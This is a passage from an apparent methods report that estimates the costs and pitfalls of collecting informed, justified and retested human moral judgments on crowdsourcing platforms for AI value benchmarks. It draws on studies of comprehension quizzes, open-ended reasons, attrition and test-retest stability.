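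Comprehension questions are better evidence of reading, but they cost more. The median time for the six-question quiz ranged from 66 to 115 seconds across the groups, or 11 to 19 seconds per question. Two questions that take 15 seconds each would add 13 cents to an answer with its own briefing, almost as much as a plain answer costs. If five items shared the briefing and the quiz, the questions would add less than three cents to each answer.

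An informed answer costs $0.67, assuming the same 90 percent yield as for plain answers. Adding two comprehension questions raises the cost to $0.82. If a quarter of respondents fail them (an illustrative figure) and the researcher discards their answers, the cost rises to $1.09.

Excluding everyone who fails the quiz will also skew a benchmark toward the judgments of highly educated people. On the first attempt, 32 percent of the parents with a graduate degree passed, compared with 12 percent of those with a high-school education or less. The groups are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

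Letting people try again is gentler, but it adds to the cost. In three of the groups, people who failed reviewed the material and retook the quiz. Two-thirds of the 113 retakers improved their score, and 29 passed. The median second attempt took between 66 and 143 seconds, depending on the design, which would cost 29 to 64 cents. A cheaper option is to show people the correct answers after the quiz and keep everyone, as Ma and colleagues did in the other three groups. This seems the better default, since a briefing is meant to inform people rather than grade them. The researcher can still calculate the label with and without those who failed, to see whether it changes.

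Of the 1,207 people who began the study, 293 finished. Most of the others left near the beginning, and the study screened out anyone without a child aged three to eight, so these losses are weak evidence of how many people would abandon a briefing. But longer sessions tire people, so a budget should allow for the possibility that briefings increase dropout.

### Writing and checking the briefings

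When 100 people each read an unshared 400-word briefing, they spend a total of 2.8 hours on it, which costs $45. At an illustrative staff wage of $30 an hour, preparing the briefing costs more than paying people to read it if preparation takes more than an hour and a half.

Drafting is a small part of the cost of a briefing. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), 149 freelance writers summarized recent scientific findings for the general public. They received an average of $19.10 for four summaries of about 96 words each. At that rate, 400 words would cost about $20. The writers did not have to look for sources, because they received an abstract, a press release and a link to the full article for each summary. Most of them did the work in early 2023, so a writer today may charge more.

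The bonus terms affected what the writers produced. Some writers could earn $5 if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if their text made a reader want to click or seemed likely to spread on social media. Summaries written for clicks or shares contained less information, and people who read only those summaries scored six to seven percentage points lower on questions about the research. It would make sense for a benchmark to tie the writer's bonus to the comprehension quiz.

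A language model can draft a briefing for almost nothing. Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, write 360 summaries, and they had broadly similar effects on readers. Value benchmarks need particular caution, though, because if the model under test or a closely related one writes the briefings, its framing may influence the human answers that researchers later compare with its own. The model would then seem to agree with people partly because its briefings had persuaded them.

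The ratings that Palta and colleagues collected suggest that this risk is real and show why balance is hard to achieve. Their rationales were meant to argue from the existing situation without introducing new evidence, yet they still changed people's minds. An opposing rationale lowered the average rating of the benchmark's official answers by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Surprisingly, a supporting rationale also lowered it, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may become suspicious when somebody argues for the obvious. When people saw both rationales, the rating fell by about 0.7 points, so a briefing with one argument for each side is not necessarily neutral. These were questions of common sense, and moral judgments may be harder to shift, but a change of half a point would matter a great deal in an item label.

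Someone whose views differ from the writer's should therefore read each briefing. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *About Us*, experts on all sides of an issue contribute to its surveys, to keep the briefings accurate and balanced and to ensure that each side's arguments are the strongest in current use. Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023) estimates that researchers can design and run such a survey within a few months, compared with more than a year for some citizens' assemblies. A few months for a handful of proposals can't be converted exactly into hours of work, but it suggests that an hour and a half per item is probably too low.

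A modest budget for one briefing might allow an hour to find and read sources, $20 for the draft, half an hour for fact-checking, and 15 minutes each for two reviewers with opposing views. At $30 an hour, the total is $80. The hours are guesses, and experts usually charge more than $30. Spread over 100 answers, preparation adds $0.80 to each. An informed answer with its own briefing then costs $1.40 before losses, nine times the price of a plain one. If five items share the briefing, the reading and preparation costs per answer both fall to a fifth, and the answer costs about $0.40.

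Invented cases take less work to prepare. Dana's city has no name, so the writer can decide that the relief fund takes five months to pay, and nobody has to verify it. But the briefing is then little more than a longer vignette. Items about real policies need sources, which go out of date. The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 questionnaire has 17 footnotes, and several cite reports from 2023.

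Updating a briefing means paying for new answers as well as for the rewrite. If the rewrite takes an hour, it costs $30 in staff time. The old answers were based on the old facts, so a new label requires another 100 informed answers, which cost $60 before losses. The alternative is to date the briefing, leave it unchanged and give the same text to every model, so that people and models judge the case on the same facts even after those facts have gone out of date.

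## Justified answers: the cost of asking for reasons

Giving a reason can take respondents a few seconds or several minutes of paid time, depending on the task. After rating Dana's notice, they might choose from a list of six reasons, such as "The tenant broke the lease" or "She kept quiet about help he needed". They might mark the passage of the vignette that mattered most to them, or write a sentence or two in their own words. The most demanding task is to write a reason and then respond to somebody else's argument against it.

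A list of six reasons, ten words each, takes 15 seconds to read at average speed, which adds seven cents to the cost of an answer. Writing the list takes a quarter of an hour of staff time, which at $30 an hour adds another seven or eight cents per answer at K = 100. According to *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, ready-made options burden respondents less than empty text boxes and produce fewer uninterpretable answers. But a list may suggest reasons that respondents didn't already have. Neuert found that lists and text boxes produced a different variety of themes, so a list is a poor way to discover reasons that the researcher hasn't thought of.

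### Copying or marking a passage

The most encouraging result on cost is in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), which collected over 10,000 judgments on MTurk about whether a web page was relevant to a search, such as a search for dogs to adopt. Some workers only rated the page on a four-point scale. Others also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the extract and 27 without. At the reference rate, the extra two seconds cost less than a cent.

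Newcomers took longer, but Kutlu and colleagues give no average in seconds, only a curve of the experienced workers' times over their first 20 tasks. Those times fell quickly when workers only had to give a rating and more slowly when they also had to find an extract. These experienced workers made up 8 percent of the workforce and supplied about half of the judgments. A value benchmark cannot rely on such a small group, because each item needs answers from about 100 different people. Very experienced workers also have habits that most respondents lack, such as using the keyboard shortcuts described in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*.

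Other measurements are less favorable. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2007 study of film reviews in which the annotators (one of the researchers and two students) needed about twice as long when they also highlighted the words supporting their verdict. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found nearly the same ratio with 178 MTurk workers and 200 short texts. Workers took 141 seconds per text to label its sentiment, 110 seconds to highlight the words supporting a label they had been given, and 263 seconds to do both, so combining the tasks saved no time. At $16 an hour, highlighting would raise the cost of an answer from $0.62 to $1.17.

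However, the recorded times look too long for texts that take seconds to read. Workers received $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for an explanation and $0.35 for both, which at those times is between $4.79 and $9.79 an hour. Yet Joshi and colleagues state that they paid more than $16 an hour. Most likely, the clock kept running while workers did something else. At $16 an hour, the payments would cover 56, 68 and 79 seconds, so highlighting would add about 23 seconds, or ten cents. This estimate is rough, but it seems more believable than two extra minutes.

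These times don't transfer easily to moral reasons. The sentence that makes a web page relevant is already on the page, so a worker who has read the page only needs to copy it. Someone who condemns Dana's notice can mark the words about the relief fund, and someone who defends it can mark the terms of the lease. But many people judge by a principle that appears nowhere in the vignette, for instance that a landlord owes more to a tenant of eleven years than to a stranger. Others may see nothing wrong and have nothing to mark. Kutlu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they required workers to prove that a page was *not* relevant, and some entered "N/A".

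### Writing a reason in one's own words

The best available guide to how long people take to give reasons in their own words is how much they write. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* reports that answers to questions asking for at least a short sentence averaged 113 characters on computers and 80 on phones, or roughly 19 and 13 words. At an illustrative speed of 30 words a minute, typing alone takes 26 to 38 seconds. A budget of 60 seconds therefore leaves about 22 to 34 seconds for thinking and corrections.

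A minute of writing lengthens the reference answer from 35 to 95 seconds and raises its cost from $0.16 to $0.42. The table shows the cost for different amounts of time spent on the reason. The last column also assumes that 17 percent of otherwise usable answers lack a proper reason and that the researcher discards them.

| Time for the reason | Whole answer | Cost before losses | Cost at 90% yield | Cost at 75% yield |
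|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 50 s | $0.22 | $0.25 | $0.30 |
| 30 s | 65 s | $0.29 | $0.32 | $0.39 |
| 60 s | 95 s | $0.42 | $0.47 | $0.56 |
| 90 s | 125 s | $0.56 | $0.62 | $0.74 |
| 120 s | 155 s | $0.69 | $0.77 | $0.92 |

Every ten seconds a respondent spends giving a reason adds more than four cents to the cost of an answer, or $4.44 for an item with 100 answers. If each reason takes two minutes, a justified answer costs over four times as much as a plain one. Even one minute per reason would lengthen a session of 40 vignettes from 23 minutes to 63.

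Researchers have some control over where in the table their study falls. In *How Much is a Box?*, Luebker (2021) asked visitors to a German salary website whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person, and invited them to explain "in a few keywords". The box was one line high, and the median explanation was 36 characters long, about six words. Luebker also cites an MTurk experiment in which an expansive request ("Please say more") drew just over 20 words on average and narrower wordings drew just over ten. Researchers who only need to know which consideration weighed most can ask for keywords and budget about 30 seconds. Those who want to see how people weigh the tenant's injury against the lease will have to ask for full sentences and pay for the longer answers.

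### Skipping and quitting

Many people skip open-ended questions if they can. Members of Pew's panel of randomly selected Americans skip about 18 percent of them, compared with 1 to 2 percent of ordinary closed questions, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. The rate depends heavily on how much thought a question takes. Only 3 percent of Democrats declined to name their preferred presidential candidate, but 52 percent of respondents skipped a question about further measures to reduce racial inequality. The skip rate for explaining a moral judgment is probably between these two, because respondents have just made the judgment but may never have put their reason into words.

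The 17 percent used in the table is the median rate that Pew found for questions asking for several sentences. Paid respondents may behave differently. Luebker reports that in an experiment by Behr (2012) on two opt-in panels, 68 to 84 percent of people gave a meaningful answer when asked to explain themselves. Requiring an answer prevents skipping, but some people then type nonsense.

Discarding answers that lack a reason would also distort the item labels. Pew Research Center found that women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less formal education skipped open questions more often than others. If those groups judge Dana differently, a label based only on justified answers will lean toward the views of people who skip less often. As with the comprehension quiz, a benchmark could report the label with and without the unjustified answers, but then it would still include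 answers that lack a reason.

Respondents quit less often than they skip, and how often they quit depends on where the text box appears. Luebker randomly assigned 22,306 visitors to see the question about their occupation with no text box, with an optional box on the same page, or with that box on the next page.

| Design | Left the survey | Declined to rate | Gave a meaningful reason |
|---|---|---|---|
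| No box | 0.9% | 16.6% | – |
| Box on the same page | 1.5% | 42.0% | 7.1% |
| Box on the next page | 2.3% | 17.5% | 6.3% |

Putting the optional box for reasons on the same page as the rating discouraged people from giving a rating at all. Luebker lost about 3.7 ratings for every meaningful comment the box collected. These visitors were unpaid and wanted to see salary figures, and the button for declining promised to take them straight there. Crowd workers would lose money by leaving, so Luebker's percentages must be far too high for Prolific, though the designs may still rank in the same order.

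Putting the box for reasons on the page after the rating protects the rating, but respondents who don't expect the box have no cause to think harder before they rate. By the second or third vignette, everyone knows they will have to give a reason, so the next-page design then provides some of the benefit of announcing the request without crowding the rating page.

Behr found that each earlier request for an explanation made people less likely to answer the next, although those who continued wrote slightly more. Luebker describes another study in which 13 percent of respondents abandoned a survey with 13 such requests and 18.4 percent abandoned one with 21. With only 120 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but even 13 percent is well above the 2.3 percent who left after a single request on the salary site. A session of 20 vignettes would contain 20 requests.

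### Answering a counterargument

A survey can also make respondents defend the reasons they write. In MicroTalk, a system built in 2016, a crowd worker answers a question, justifies the answer, reads another worker's argument for the opposite answer, and then decides whether to switch. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced this single exchange with a live chat between two workers who disagreed, and compared the two approaches.

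The test had 23 difficult questions about whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place. The official rules are intricate. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not count as living in the city. Live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while the single exchange raised it by 6.8 points. The groups were small, with 38 people in the discussions and 12 in the single exchanges, but the difference was statistically significant.

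A discussion also took far longer, averaging 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds to read a counterargument and reconsider. Chen and colleagues paid $0.50 for a discussion and $0.05 for a reconsideration. They attribute the higher cost largely to paying people while they waited for their partner to reply. At the reference rate, the times would cost $1.00 and $0.06.

For Dana's case, a rating, a written reason and a single counterargument would take 109 seconds and cost $0.48, while adding a live discussion would bring the total to 320 seconds and $1.42. The first estimate is probably too low, because a 50-word counterargument takes 13 seconds just to read, which leaves one second to think about it. Allowing 30 seconds for the counterargument would raise the cost to $0.56. Live discussion is also harder to organize, since both people must be online at once and must disagree.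 If 95 of 100 people condemn the notice, the five who defend it would each have to argue with 19 opponents.

These questions had correct answers, so the gain in accuracy does not carry over to a value benchmark. When a worker changed sides in the *Cicero* experiment, Chen and colleagues could check whether the new answer was right. In about 18 percent of cases, the worker switched because they had learned something about the rules, which has no equivalent in Dana's case. In 79 percent, an argument had convinced them. On a moral question, a switch of that kind could reflect better judgment or just a more persuasive opponent. Discussion also makes the answers depend on one another. If one eloquent respondent persuades ten others, the label's eleven answers represent fewer than eleven independent opinions.

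Even where there is a correct answer, arguments may not be the best use of the money. Kutlu and colleagues report that MicroTalk's developers got higher accuracy for the same budget by buying more plain answers instead. In the reference case, the price of 100 justified answers would buy about 270 plain ones. For a value benchmark, the larger sample is the better purchase only if the problem is too few respondents rather than hasty answers.

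### What the written reasons are good for

Written reasons can also help screen out careless respondents. Kutlu and colleagues argue that inventing a plausible reason for a random rating takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. Their results fit this argument. A single worker who supplied an extract agreed with the official verdict on a page 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a worker who gave only a rating, even though the researchers ignored the extracts. Three workers who supplied extracts did better than five who did not.

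Two things weaken the case for asking people to justify their moral judgments. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labeling study in which asking people to explain their answers in their own words, with no further step, did not improve accuracy. Chatbots can also now write a plausible reason for any rating in seconds, so a well-written explanation is weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2020.

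Reasons also allow reviewers to audit individual answers. In another version of the web-page task, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and extract and could correct the rating. Each review took 26 seconds, and the reviewers fixed 82 percent of the errors without introducing any. A reviewer of moral judgments has no right answer to check against and can only catch slips, as when someone writes that Dana had no business hiding the fund but rates her notice "not at all wrong". Such slips appear to be rare, since only seven of the 994 meaningful reasons that Luebker collected contradicted the rating. At that rate, paying reviewers 12 cents per answer would cost about $16 for each contradiction found, which would buy 100 new plain answers.

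The main benefit of asking for reasons probably comes from analyzing what people write. Luebker's closed question showed that shop workers were unusually likely to advise against their own occupation. Their comments cited low pay and awkward hours, which were predictable, and disrespectful customers, which were not. In a value benchmark, reasons could reveal a difference that ratings alone would not: a model and the public might both condemn Dana's notice, the model because she concealed the fund and most people because she evicted an injured man. The two would then be likely to disagree about a vignette with no fund in it.

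Coding the reasons, or sorting them into categories, used to be the expensive part. In Luebker's study, two coders read all 1,127 comments. They agreed almost perfectly on which comments were meaningful and somewhat less well on their topics. If each coder needs 20 seconds per comment at $30 an hour, double coding costs 33 cents per comment, more than the 27 cents that the respondent and the platform together receive for a minute of writing.

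A language model can do the same sorting for very little money. Suppose, for illustration, that each request contains 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), including the instructions, and that a million tokens cost $3. Sorting 100,000 reasons would then cost $300, or about a third of a cent each. Researchers would still need to check the model's sorting against people's. Having two coders read a sample of 500 reasons takes five and a half hours and costs $167, however large the benchmark is. As with the briefings, a model that the benchmark will later test should not do the sorting, because it might reject reasons that differ from those it would give.

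### Whether giving a reason changes the rating

All of this makes written reasons affordable, but there is little evidence that asking for them makes ratings "reflective". In the closest test, by Kneer and colleagues, asking for reasons had no clear effect on judgments about knowledge. Kutlu and colleagues did find gains, but from having workers copy extracts, which may have helped by making them look at the page properly. A 100-word vignette leaves less room for that kind of improvement. Palta and colleagues found that *reading* arguments changed people's ratings, but the raters had not written those arguments themselves.

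A researcher can test whether asking for reasons changes the ratings on a particular benchmark before paying for reasons on every item. Fifty vignettes, each rated by 100 people who give a reason and 100 who do not, would cost about $3,200 at a 90 percent yield. Random assignment to the two groups is essential, and so is counting the ratings of people who skip the reason, since dropping them could itself create a difference. Chance alone would often separate the groups by five or ten percentage points on a single vignette, but a consistent shift of a few points should be visible across all 50. If there is no such shift, the ratings can come from plain answers at $0.17 each, with a much smaller number of written reasons collected for the analysis.

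## Asking again: delayed retests, attrition and same-session repeats

A retest costs a little more than two plain answers. It needs no briefing or written reason, but the researcher also pays people who rate an item once and never return, and people who return but fail the checks.

### The price of a usable pair

Spread over the people who pass the checks both times, these payments give the cost of a usable pair:

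**cost per usable pair = (first ratings + second ratings) × cost per rating ÷ usable pairs**

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), cited by Boerstler and colleagues, paid 461 people on Prolific $1 each to judge six dilemmas in which someone can save five people by causing one death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. They judged the same cases again 6 to 8 days later for another $1, with the characters renamed to make the repetition less obvious.

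In the first wave, 67 people failed an attention check, which left 394. In the second, 356 people returned and 68 of them failed, which left 288. The 356 almost certainly came from the 394 who had passed, since 356 minus the 68 second-wave failures is exactly the final 288. If so, only 38 people dropped out, while 135 failed a check. Of the people who passed the first check and returned, 19 percent failed the second, compared with 15 percent of the full group in the first wave, so passing once does not guarantee attention a week later.

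If Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid everyone who finished a wave, they spent $817 on 1,728 usable pairs (288 people times six dilemmas), or $0.47 per pair. If no one had dropped out or failed a check, a pair would have cost $0.33. Dropout alone would have raised that to $0.35, and failed checks alone to $0.45. These figures cover only payments to participants. Prolific's academic fee of one third would raise the $0.47 to $0.63.

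They also invited the 288 back for a third wave, for another $1 plus a $1.25 bonus for completing all three. Of the 262 who finished it, 241 passed the check. Total pay comes to about $1,407, or $0.97 for each usable set of three ratings, twice the price of a pair. The bonus is almost a quarter of the total.

Suppose 90 percent of respondents to Dana's vignette pass in each wave, and 90 percent of those who pass the first wave return for the second. The numbers are then almost the same as in the earlier example, and each pair still costs $0.39. Two usable plain answers from different people cost $0.35.

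The platform's set-up can add to this. Prolific's *How to run longitudinal studies* explains that approving a participant's first submission both releases the payment and makes them eligible for the next wave. A researcher who pays people despite failed checks may therefore pay them twice, which would add about two cents per pair. Prolific's *How do I set up a longitudinal / multi-part study?* describes an older method, in which the researcher invites chosen participants to a separate follow-up study. That takes more work but leaves out the people who failed the checks.

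### How many people come back

The best evidence on retention comes from *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific. It had five sessions, spaced one, two or four weeks apart, and paid £6 an hour, £9 an hour, or £9 an hour plus a completion bonus. The share of participants who completed all five sessions was 80 percent at one-week intervals and 50 percent at four-week intervals. Pay had no significant effect. Jones (2026) adds in Prolific's guidance for researchers, *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies*, that raising the effective hourly rate by 80 percent changed retention by less than three percentage points.

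Five sessions require four returns. If losses were spread evenly across them, about 95 percent of people came back each time at one-week intervals and 84 percent at four-week intervals. A retest needs only one return, but dropout tends to be highest before the first return. *Redefining Loyalty* describes a three-wave survey around the 2024 US presidential election in which between 24 and 42 percent of each political group dropped out after the first wave and 5 to 16 percent after the second.

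Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a much larger project, *Twin-2K-500*. They put 500 questions to people on Prolific in three weekly waves, then repeated 88 of the questions two weeks later. About 10 percent of the 2,509 people who started did not return for the second wave. Of the 2,154 who completed the first three waves, fewer than 5 percent missed the fourth, despite the longer gap. A benchmark that needs several sessions anyway could save some money by repeating items in the last one, if people first rate those items late enough in the series to keep the gap short.

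In *A multisample demonstration of using the prolific platform for repeated assessment*, 377 of 429 people returned after two weeks. *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* (2019) reports that 254 of 331 people answered a follow-up survey on vaccination after about a year. Most of those who didn't answer had left the platform, and 97 percent of those still active took part. The election survey had a lower return rate than either study after only five weeks, with 489 of 723 people returning.

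Retention was lower on MTurk. Qureshi, Hays and Herman (2024), in *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, surveyed 1,678 people with back pain, and 983 (59%) responded again after three months. The first survey's instructions did not mention a follow-up, which may have lowered retention. The rate is still not far below the average of about two-thirds that Chandler, Litman and Robinson found across 176 follow-up tasks in *Using Mechanical Turk to Collect Longitudinal Data*.

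The table applies these return rates to Dana's vignette, still assuming that 90 percent of people pass the checks in each wave.

| Gap and platform | Came back | Cost per usable pair | Starters needed for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, Prolific | 90% | $0.39 | 137 |
| Two weeks, Prolific | 88% | $0.39 | 140 |
| Five weeks, election survey | 68% | $0.46 | 183 |
| Twelve months, Prolific | 77% | $0.42 | 161 |
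| Three months, MTurk | 59% | $0.50 | 211 |

Losing four people in ten instead of one adds only 11 cents to the cost of a pair, because each person who never returns adds only the cost of a first rating. Dropout has a larger effect on recruitment, since 100 pairs then require 211 people instead of 137. Prolific's planning calculator assumes by default that 80 percent of participants continue from one wave to the next. At that rate a pair costs $0.41, which is a sensible figure for budgeting without a pilot.

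One experiment appears to contradict the finding that pay hardly matters, but its higher pay mainly helped people finish a tedious first session. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, paid some Prolific participants $7.25 an hour and others twice as much for a two-part study. Among those who received only basic instructions, higher pay cut attrition from 44 percent to 24 percent. But of the 73 dropouts across all groups, 65 left during the first part, which required them to install software and play two ten-minute games. Only eight of the 160 people who finished the games failed to complete the survey that followed. Seven of those eight were in the lower-paid groups, so pay may have helped a little there too. The lower rate is below Prolific's current minimum.

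Completion bonuses are popular, but there is little evidence for them. Toubia and colleagues paid $6 or $7 per wave and $10 for finishing all four, so each person who finished received $37. Total pay was about $82,000, or $39.89 for each of the 2,058 people who finished. Payments to dropouts therefore added less than $3 per finisher, while the bonus added $10. For a retest of 40 vignettes, a $2 bonus would add at least five cents to each pair, which is more than the researcher would save even if the bonus brought everyone back.

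Choosing experienced participants costs nothing extra. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* found that experience on the platform predicted retention better than any other personal characteristic, and Jones reports that participants had 23 percent higher odds of completing all sessions for every additional 1,000 approved submissions. Ritchey and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of people who had completed only one previous task on Prolific were gone after two weeks. But experienced participants have seen many moral dilemmas before and may recognize the genre.

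### Who drops out, and what that does to a label

People who return for a retest differ from those who drop out. In the year-long vaccination study, women and older participants were more likely to return. In Qureshi and colleagues' study, respondents were more likely to drop out if they were younger, Hispanic, in severe pain, or had taken a long time over the first survey. Losing slow respondents is a concern for reflective designs because some of them are presumably answering carefully. In the election survey, attrition was highest among Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, a rare combination of views that is particularly important for a value benchmark to represent.

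Attrition still usually has little effect on an item label. Suppose that 60 percent of one half of the sample and 80 percent of the other half condemn Dana's notice, so the label is 70 percent. If the first group loses 42 percent of its members and the second loses 24 percent, the highest and lowest rates in the election survey, the label rises to just over 71 percent. Attrition seriously distorts a label only if the groups disagree sharply and leave at very different rates.

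A retest also lets researchers check for this without collecting new data, by comparing the first ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed. Weighting the remaining people to resemble the original sample can only partly help. Qureshi and colleagues' weighted sample came close to the original on demographics and health conditions, but differed more on pain scores. A value benchmark could face the same problem if people with unusual moral views leave for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

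### How often answers change

In the dilemma study, the correlation between first and second ratings was .66, where 1 means that the first rating predicts the second perfectly and 0 that it doesn't help predict it. About half of the ratings changed from one week to the next, by an average of nearly two points out of seven. On average, 14 percent of participants switched between "should" and "should not" (8 to 20 percent across the six dilemmas). Another 11 percent moved onto or off the neutral midpoint.

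These dilemmas are extreme, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar correlations in earlier research on other moral questions. The kidney comparisons studied by Boerstler and colleagues show that an item's difficulty matters more than the type of question. In their larger study, nearly all the instability occurred on the contested comparisons, where participants gave their usual answer 86 to 88 percent of the time. The smaller study described patients by four features instead of five, and stability on its harder comparisons was 90 to 95 percent.

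Averages hide large differences between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study always gave their usual answer, and individual stability on the contested comparisons ranged from 100 percent to 50 percent, the level expected from coin-flipping.

Repeating short items is cheap. Participants took an average of 8.5 seconds per repeated comparison, so ten answers to the same comparison would cost $0.38 before losses, about as much as a single pair of ratings for Dana. The design was expensive because it scheduled ten long sessions, which only 17 of 30 people completed in the smaller study and a lower share completed in the larger one.

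### Telling a change of mind from noise

People may change a rating because they thought again about the tenant's injury or because they were tired that day. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used their third wave to find out which was more common. If people had changed their judgments for good reasons, the new judgments should have lasted. But participants who changed a rating between the first and second waves were more likely than others to change it again between the second and third.

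They also asked participants directly whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone since the study began. Just under half said they had, and 16 percent said that this had changed their mind about at least one dilemma. These people accounted for only about a sixth of all rating changes, and just under a fifth of the changes that crossed the midpoint. People may forget why they changed a rating, or not notice that they did, so the true share of changes due to reflection could be higher. Still, a week's delay gives people time to reflect, but more than half of the participants apparently did not think about the dilemmas again.

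To find out why answers changed, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each of their 404 participants gave to each feature of a patient in each session. Participants whose answers were stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their earlier answers the more considered ones, or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need data on people's reasons.

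A third rating can separate noise from lasting change, and not everyone needs to give one. If people have a settled view and occasionally slip, the third rating should match the second about half the time, but if they have changed their minds, it should nearly always match the second. For 50 items with 100 pairs each, a reversal rate of 14 percent yields 700 reversed pairs. Collecting a third rating for only those pairs would cost about $110 before allowing for dropouts, although the researcher would want to mix in some other items to make the selection less obvious.

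Even a lasting change may not result from reflection. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, 607 Americans received text messages with headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, they rated these acts as less unethical than ones they had not seen before. Reading about Dana once, a week earlier, is much less exposure and may have a negligible effect on a retest. But if the second ratings are more lenient across many items, familiarity is one possible cause, and a third rating would not rule it out.

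The most direct method is to show respondents both of their answers to each item they reversed on, at the end of the second session, and ask which rating they stand by and why. If this takes 15 seconds per item, it costs seven cents per reversal, but only one pair in seven contains a reversal, so the average cost per pair rises by one cent. The survey software has to carry over the first answers, and people may invent a reason on the spot, as they may whenever a survey asks them to justify an answer.

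### Repeating in the same session

Researchers can also let people reconsider immediately, and the mildest way is to ask them to confirm their answer. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues followed every choice with a window showing which patient was about to receive the kidney and a button to go back. On the repeated comparisons, participants went back less than 2 percent of the time, even for contested pairs. Their answers to those pairs varied far more between presentations, so asking for confirmation catches little besides accidental clicks.

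In a stronger version, people make the whole judgment again. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Participants scored zero for a pair if they rated both cases the same, and five if they rated them at opposite extremes. They then judged all the cases again in one of three formats.

| Format of the second round | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction |
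|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.1 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.1 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after a consistency prompt | 5.3 | 2.8 | 48% |

The prompt showed participants their own first answers and asked whether these were consistent. Showing the two cases side by side rather than on separate screens made a clear difference. The further gain from the prompt was not statistically significant, and people completely resolved almost the same share of inconsistent pairs with the prompt (51 percent) as without it (52 percent).

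This is better evidence of reconsideration than most retests provide, because the average score would have stayed the same if the second round had just contained as much random error as the first. But some participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, especially after the prompt. Greater consistency also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since people can become consistent by changing the better of two judgments to match the worse. And participants left 30 percent of the inconsistencies unchanged, including some they had acknowledged.

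For Dana, the side-by-side format requires a matching case, perhaps a manager who gives notice to an injured shopkeeper on the same terms. Someone has to write that case, and people may disagree about whether losing a shop is morally equivalent to losing a home. Unless the second case is also used as a benchmark item, the format roughly doubles the rating time for each label.

Rating a single vignette twice in one session saves only 4 to 14 cents over the one-week retest, which costs $0.39. If the vignette stays on the screen and the second look takes 15 seconds, the two ratings take 50 seconds and cost $0.25 at a 90 percent yield. If respondents read everything again, the cost is $0.35.

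The main benefit of paying for a delay is that respondents forget their first answers. Someone who rated Dana's notice a 3 ten minutes ago can repeat the 3 from memory, which makes their opinion look more settled than it is. After a week, with the names changed and other cases in between, the second rating is closer to a fresh measurement. A delay is therefore better for estimating how much random error the answers contain. A side-by-side comparison in one session seems more promising for getting people to correct themselves, although no experiment described here tested the two methods against each other.

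A delayed retest also lengthens data collection and has to be planned in advance. With a one-week gap, collection takes at least a week longer than a single session, plus the days needed to review and approve the first wave. Prolific does not allow researchers to add waves after publishing the first, so if they find a contested item in the plain answers, they cannot add a retest to the same project. They would have to set up a separate follow-up study for the participants concerned.

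### Which answer becomes the label

When a respondent rates Dana's notice "wrong" in the first wave and "not wrong" in the second, the researcher needs a rule for the label. Suppose again that 80 percent of people think the notice wrong and that everyone gives the opposite answer one time in ten. The different rules produce these labels:

| Rule | Share who call the notice wrong |
|---|---|
| First answers only | 74% |
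| Second answers only | 74% |
| All answers from both waves | 74% |
| Only people who gave the same answer twice | 79% |
| First answers, corrected for the reversal rate | 80% |

Averaging the two waves doesn't reduce the distortion, because both contain the same kind of error. Dropping people who contradicted themselves removes most of the distortion, but it also removes everyone who changed their mind for a good reason or is truly torn.

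The correction uses the pairs to estimate how often people slip. If each answer has a chance *e* of being a slip, two answers from the same person disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A slip rate of 10 percent produces disagreement in 18 percent of pairs, so a researcher who observes 18 percent can work back to 10. The true share is then:

**true share = (observed share − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*)**

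With an observed share of 74 percent, this gives 0.64 ÷ 0.8, or 80 percent. The 14 percent of reversals in the dilemma study would imply a slip rate of about 7.6 percent, which would correct an observed 70 percent to 74. The formula assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions, that everyone slips equally often and that nobody really changes their mind. The second assumption is false, because individual stability varied widely among the kidney participants. The result is therefore better used to indicate how large the distortion might be than to replace the label.

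The rules also differ when opinion really changes between waves. If 74 percent condemn the notice in the first wave and 66 percent in the second, pooling the answers gives 70 percent, which matches neither wave. The second answers are better to use if respondents can give reasons for the change and a third rating confirms it. Otherwise it is safer to publish both shares and check whether the comparison with the model depends on which one is used.

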